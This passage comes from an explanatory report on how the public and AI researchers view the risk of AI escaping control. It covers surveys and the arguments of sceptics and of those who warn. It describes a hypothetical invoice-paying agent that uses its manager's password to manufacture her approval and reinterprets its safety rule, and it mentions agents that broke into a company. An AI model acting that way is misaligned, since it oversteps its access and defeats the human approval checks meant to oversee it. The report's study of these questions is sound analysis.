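The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used each range's midpoint, so the median could only jump from one midpoint to another. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

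Most of the movement came from people who had heard little about the subject.

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

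Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates. This suggests that an argument has most effect on people who have not heard it before. The self-described experts became less confident, but that result depends on two people.

These newcomers were unusual because they had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and people who find the idea absurd would mostly have stayed away. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed with the extinction statement, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll. About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who answered the first survey did not answer the second, perhaps because some were unimpressed and left. Others may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. No comparison group heard a different talk, and Soares himself was one of the two people who reported the results.

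Even so, the study is useful evidence that a conversation that includes objections can shift the views of people willing to listen. It does not show which argument shifted them. Someone who started out believing that machines can only follow their programs might have given up that belief, or might have kept it and become more afraid of what people will order machines to do.

### Correcting the belief itself

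None of these experiments was designed to change people's minds about whether a machine can do only what it is programmed to do. The closest are the studies in which a "learning" label or an improving record changed what people thought of an algorithm. Those studies corrected, or at least weakened, a belief about how machines work, but nobody then asked the participants about rogue AI.

The missing experiment would start with people who agree that generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do. Half would work through an example like the learned spam filter, which blocks the school's invoice although nobody wrote a rule telling it to. The other half would spend the same amount of time learning how computer chips are made. Everyone would then say whether an AI system could do something its developers had tried to prevent, how likely they thought this was, and how much it worried them.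 The researchers would ask the same questions a month later to see whether any effect had lasted.

If the spam filter changed what people believed about programming and also made them think rogue AI was more likely, the programming argument would be a real reason for their calm. If it changed only what they believed about programming, they were probably using the argument to explain an opinion they held for other reasons. Some might instead argue that even a machine that learns has no wants, or that people can still turn it off. Others might conclude, as Reich and colleagues' participants did, that they can trust a machine that learns from its mistakes.

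## What AI experts think, and how their views compare with the public's

AI researchers expect much more good from AI than the public does, and on average they think it is less likely to escape human control. Many still see a real chance of catastrophe. A sizeable minority accept versions of the arguments that AI has no wants of its own and that people could switch it off.

### Who counts as an expert

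There is no official list of AI experts, so survey organizers usually write to people who have published at AI conferences. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four such surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the third, which asked 2,778 researchers almost the same questions as before. AI Impacts found them through six leading venues, compared with two in 2022, when about 700 people took part.

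Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) reports a survey of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, conducted between August and October 2024. The researchers found the experts through lists of authors and presenters at 21 conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. Nobody has reliable population figures for AI experts, so the researchers could not weight these answers as they do the public's, and the results describe only the experts who replied.

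People who have published papers on AI may not be good at predicting its effects on the world. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' combined forecast was that machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every possible task by 2047. For the full automation of every occupation, the date was 2116. The two dates should be close, since occupations consist of tasks. Some studies survey practised forecasters instead, but they may know less about AI. A joint review such as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* avoids such inconsistencies but doesn't show how many experts hold each view.

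People who dislike AI may also never become AI experts. In an interview with Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, an interviewer from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, suggested that people who expected AI to harm them might not go into the field. Yam agreed that they might not stay in it either.

### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, often called "P(doom)", range from almost nothing to near certainty. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun at less than 1%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people to find the reasons for these differences.

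Some of the respondents were experts only in a loose sense, because a year's professional experience or graduate-level coursework was enough to qualify. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. To find objections that experts make, Field used a language model to extract them from 42 interviews with AI researchers, then turned the most common ones into statements that respondents could agree or disagree with.

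The averages in the table are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
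| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods of machine learning can produce AGI | 27% | 2.40 for academics, 3.57 for safety researchers | | 2.29 |

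Field's abstract gives the first figure as 78%. The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from just seven people.

The statements about tools and turning AI off are similar to the arguments that AI has no wants and that people can switch it off. More than a third of these experts agreed with each statement, so these views aren't limited to people who know little about computers.

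Field found that people who thought the risks were overstated also tended to see future AI as a tool without goals and to think that humans could always turn it off. Field calls this outlook "AI as a controllable tool". People who expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe, an outlook Field calls "AI as an uncontrollable agent". The two outlooks resemble the "tool" and "thinking machine" views in Robert Lee's 1963 survey.

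Field's analysis grouped statements, though, and the respondents don't divide as neatly as the statements do. Since 77% said researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said those risks are overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both. They may think that colleagues exaggerate the danger but that it still deserves some work.

Responses also varied with when, if ever, people wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon rated the statement about turning AI off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted AGI gave the statement 1.8. Trusting that AI can be turned off gives people good reason to want AGI soon, but wanting AGI soon may also motivate that trust.

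### Does knowing more make experts worry?

Field also asked how well people knew some ideas from research on AI safety.

| Idea | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem (making AI reliably pursue human values and interests) | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI as it becomes more capable than people) | 23% | 58% |
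| Instrumental convergence (different goals lead to the same steps, such as self-preservation) | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed) | 8% | 77% |

Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

People who knew AI safety concepts worried more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Of those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AI would be a tool without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

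Knowing about safety research may make people worry more, but worry could equally lead people to the research. Someone who fears that AI will escape control is more likely to read about scalable oversight, and may make a career of it. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship, so they were bound to know the terms.

The seven safety researchers don't explain the whole difference. About 26 people in the sample knew the idea of scalable oversight, and 15% of them, or about four, agreed. None of the safety researchers could have agreed, because their average was only 1.29. If all seven were among the 26, then about four of the other 19 agreed, or 21%, which is still about half the figure for people who didn't know the idea. With only 19 people, however, the remaining difference could be chance.

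A better test is to teach people something and see whether they change their minds. Field gave participants one of four short passages: three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions changed too little to distinguish from chance. However, only 87 people got past this stage, and five minutes' reading may be too little to change a professional's mind. The longer warnings that Hou and colleagues used did change the views of members of the public.

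Sceptics can also point out that the most worried participants knew slightly less about machine learning. This might explain their worry, just as unfamiliarity with safety research might explain why others are less worried.

### The chance of an extremely bad outcome

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68% of researchers thought that good outcomes from AI as capable as people were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists also gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. That group made up about a third of all the researchers (0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33). Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

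Between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The 13-point difference suggests that many had no settled number in mind, but even the lower figure suggests that more than a fringe of the field takes the danger seriously.

These answers are now three years old, and researchers' views can change fast. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their estimate of when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier.

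### The same questions for experts and the public

Pew Research Center put many of the same questions to its experts and to 5,410 American adults in 2024.

| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the country over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to make people more productive | 17% | 74% |
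| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |
| AI is unlikely to cause major harm to humans | 18% | 46% |
| Extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |

The experts were far more hopeful than the public, but fewer than half thought major harm was unlikely. The table leaves out the 34% who chose "somewhat likely", were unsure or gave no answer. "Major harm" can also include harm that doesn't involve rogue AI.

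The public was more willing than experts to believe that AI will come to think independently. Four in ten adults considered this likely within 20 years, while 48% of experts called it unlikely. These answers suggest the opposite of the common view that experts are more likely than laypeople to see AI as a developing mind. However, experts may have set a higher standard for "thinking".

Among the experts, 63% of men expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 36% of women. The overall figure of 56% implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%. This imbalance can't account for the gap with the public, because only 22% of men and 12% of women in the general population expected a positive impact.

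Experts' views also varied by employer. Sixty percent of those at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies. Experts and the public had similar views on regulation, with 56% of experts and about six in ten adults more worried that the government would do too little than too much.

Experts and the public may worry about different things. Yam told 80,000 Hours about a survey in which 57% of American adults rated AI's risks to society as high. When those adults explained why in their own words, the largest group, 27%, feared that people would lose abilities and human connections. Another 17% of them, or about one in ten of all adults, mentioned loss of control. Some had *The Terminator* in mind, but one answer that Yam read out was about governments regulating too slowly, so the loss-of-control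 category includes more than fears of machines disobeying people.

### Whether people will be able to control AI

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked directly about loss of control in a German study, *Misalignments in AI Perception*. They compared 119 academics who worked on AI, most of whom lived in Germany, with 1,100 members of the German public (1,110 in the abstract). Each person rated 15 of 71 things that AI might do or cause within ten years.

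People rated how likely each was on a six-point scale, which the researchers converted to a scale from −100 to +100. The figures below are average ratings, not percentages of people.

| Within ten years, AI... | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |
| has its own consciousness | −52 | −11 |
| considers humans a threat | −47 | −12 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 |
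| is always subordinate to us in working life | −15 | −5 |
| makes independent decisions that affect our lives | +57 | +34 |
| is misused by criminals | +91 | +68 |

The public leaned towards thinking that people will lose control of AI, and the experts leaned against it. The gap is about one step on the six-point scale, where the two middle answers convert to −20 and +20. An average near −20 might mean that most experts were mildly doubtful, or that most were firmly doubtful and a minority were convinced.

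Experts were nevertheless more confident than the public that AI will make independent decisions affecting people's lives. They seem to expect machines that act on their own in some sense but that people can still control, like the bill-paying agent after its manager returns from holiday. They also didn't expect AI to always stay subordinate at work. Their small difference from the public on that point means little, because only about 25 experts rated each item.

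Experts thought losing control would be a serious matter. When rating how good or bad each development would be, experts gave loss of control a score of −51 and the public gave it −46.

### Why optimists can still worry

Brauner and colleagues also examined how people weigh risks and benefits when forming an overall opinion of AI. Perceived benefits had about three times as much influence as perceived risks for experts, and about twice as much for the public. This might suggest that experts like AI because they care less about risk.

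The study's own numbers suggest a simpler explanation. With every rating on a scale from −1 to +1, the formula that best fits the experts is:

overall opinion = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

The public's average ratings were 0.347 for risk and −0.052 for benefit. Putting these into the experts' formula gives −0.101 − 0.068 − 0.032 = −0.20, which is almost exactly the public's actual opinion of AI. Experts, whose average opinion was −0.04, like AI more because they see more benefit and less risk. If they saw the same risks and benefits as the public, they would probably like it about as little.

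Much of that benefit is unrelated to whether AI can escape control. In the Pew Research Center survey, 84% of experts expected AI to improve medical care, compared with 44% of the public. A researcher who expects better cancer diagnosis, and also thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe, can truthfully say that AI will probably be good for the country and still take that risk very seriously.

### The sceptics' case

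Experts who doubt that AI will go rogue rarely argue that it can only do what it is programmed to do. They know that nobody writes a trained model's weights by hand, and many have trained such models. Some doubt that present methods can produce a machine that could escape control. Others think engineers and institutions will keep such a machine in check.

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. He is the best-known critic of current methods, and argues that making language models larger will not produce human-level intelligence, because a model trained mainly to predict text gains only a shallow understanding of the physical world and can't plan well within it. Several of Field's respondents agreed. One thought neural networks could never produce AGI, and another wrote that language models have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives".

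LeCun expects more capable machines eventually, but with a different design from today's. He thinks engineers will build objectives and limits into them and gradually make them safer, as they did with jet engines. He also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, which people have because they evolved as social animals. He accepts that future machines will have goals, unlike those who argue that machines don't want anything, but he claims that designers will be able to choose those goals well.

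In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as organisations learned to use them. They expect AI to spread gradually too, because institutions such as hospitals and banks can't safely hand over important decisions until they have tested a system and satisfied their regulators. A system would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones, so dangerous faults should usually be found early.

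They also think that people can control AI without first working out how to give it the right values. Companies can monitor a system, restrict its access and require approval for risky actions, as they do with staff and ordinary software. The bill-paying agent, for example, could not have used its manager's password if the company had blocked the agent's access to her email.

Other sceptics think talk of rogue AI hides the people responsible for harm. One of Field's respondents considered "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" a more pressing risk than evil AI. Another worried about slow damage to society, such as fake news and growing inequality.

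Unlike the programming argument, these predictions can be tested against events. The incidents of July 2026 count against the view that language models can't pursue objectives, because agents built on them spent days breaking into a real company. But those agents fell well short of human-level general intelligence, so LeCun could still be right about the limits of the method.

The same incidents are mixed evidence about how well institutions handle AI risks. OpenAI missed early warnings but paused some training afterwards, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a company to respond to a failure.

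### The reply from those who warn

Bengio and Hinton are the most prominent of the researchers who warn that people could lose control of AI. Bengio's main reply to sceptics such as LeCun, whom he has debated many times, is that they should have to prove that AI is safe. He argues that nobody can show how to reliably control even current advanced systems. Because a mistake could be irreversible, he wants very strong evidence of safety before people stop worrying, and he thinks most arguments against worrying fall far short of that standard.

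He doesn't think the limits of present methods are strong evidence. Before ChatGPT, he and most other researchers expected abilities like its own to take decades. Writing in 2024, he accepted that chatbots reasoned and planned less well than people. But he argued that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, already planned better than people within that game, and that a single breakthrough might combine the abilities of both kinds of system. Since nobody can rule that out, he thinks governments can't wait until they are sure before acting.

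Bengio's objection to engineering control starts with a system that has a main goal and a safety rule written in ordinary language. Nothing goes wrong if the system can easily achieve the goal while respecting every reasonable reading of the rule. Otherwise, it has a reason to look for a reading that permits what it needs to do.

Suppose an agent has the goal G of paying every invoice by Friday and must follow the rule S, "get the manager's approval". While the manager is at work, the agent can satisfy both. When she is on holiday, it can do so only if it counts an approval entered with her password as her approval. Programmers can forbid that interpretation once they have thought of it, but a more capable system will find more interpretations that they haven't thought of.

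This objection is weaker against the restrictions that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, because an agent with no means of opening an email account can't get into it by reinterpreting its instructions. It still applies if the agent is better at finding security flaws than the people who set the restrictions, as OpenAI's agents sometimes were.

Bengio also doesn't trust institutions to be careful enough while companies and countries are racing each other. He points out that if they could coordinate perfectly, they wouldn't need to solve the control problem, because they could agree not to build any AI that might escape control. He doubts that well-behaved AI systems would protect people from rogue ones simply by outnumbering them. A rogue system could choose a weapon that favours the attacker, such as an engineered virus, which might kill many people before anyone found a cure.

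Some critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, even if he is unlikely to exist, because the stakes are infinite. Bengio replies that the probability isn't tiny, since the median researcher in the 2023 survey gave extinction-level harm a 5% chance. He compares such estimates to economists' long-term forecasts, which deserve some weight but can't settle policy alone. A sceptic could answer that researchers whose forecasts for the automation of tasks and of occupations are 69 years apart don't know whether the chance is 5% or 0.05%. If so, they also can't be confident that it is negligible.

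The two sides differ most over whether people will learn from small failures before a large one happens. LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that they will, as with earlier technologies. Although failures so far have been survivable, Bengio fears that people may not get many chances to correct mistakes with a system more capable than they are.
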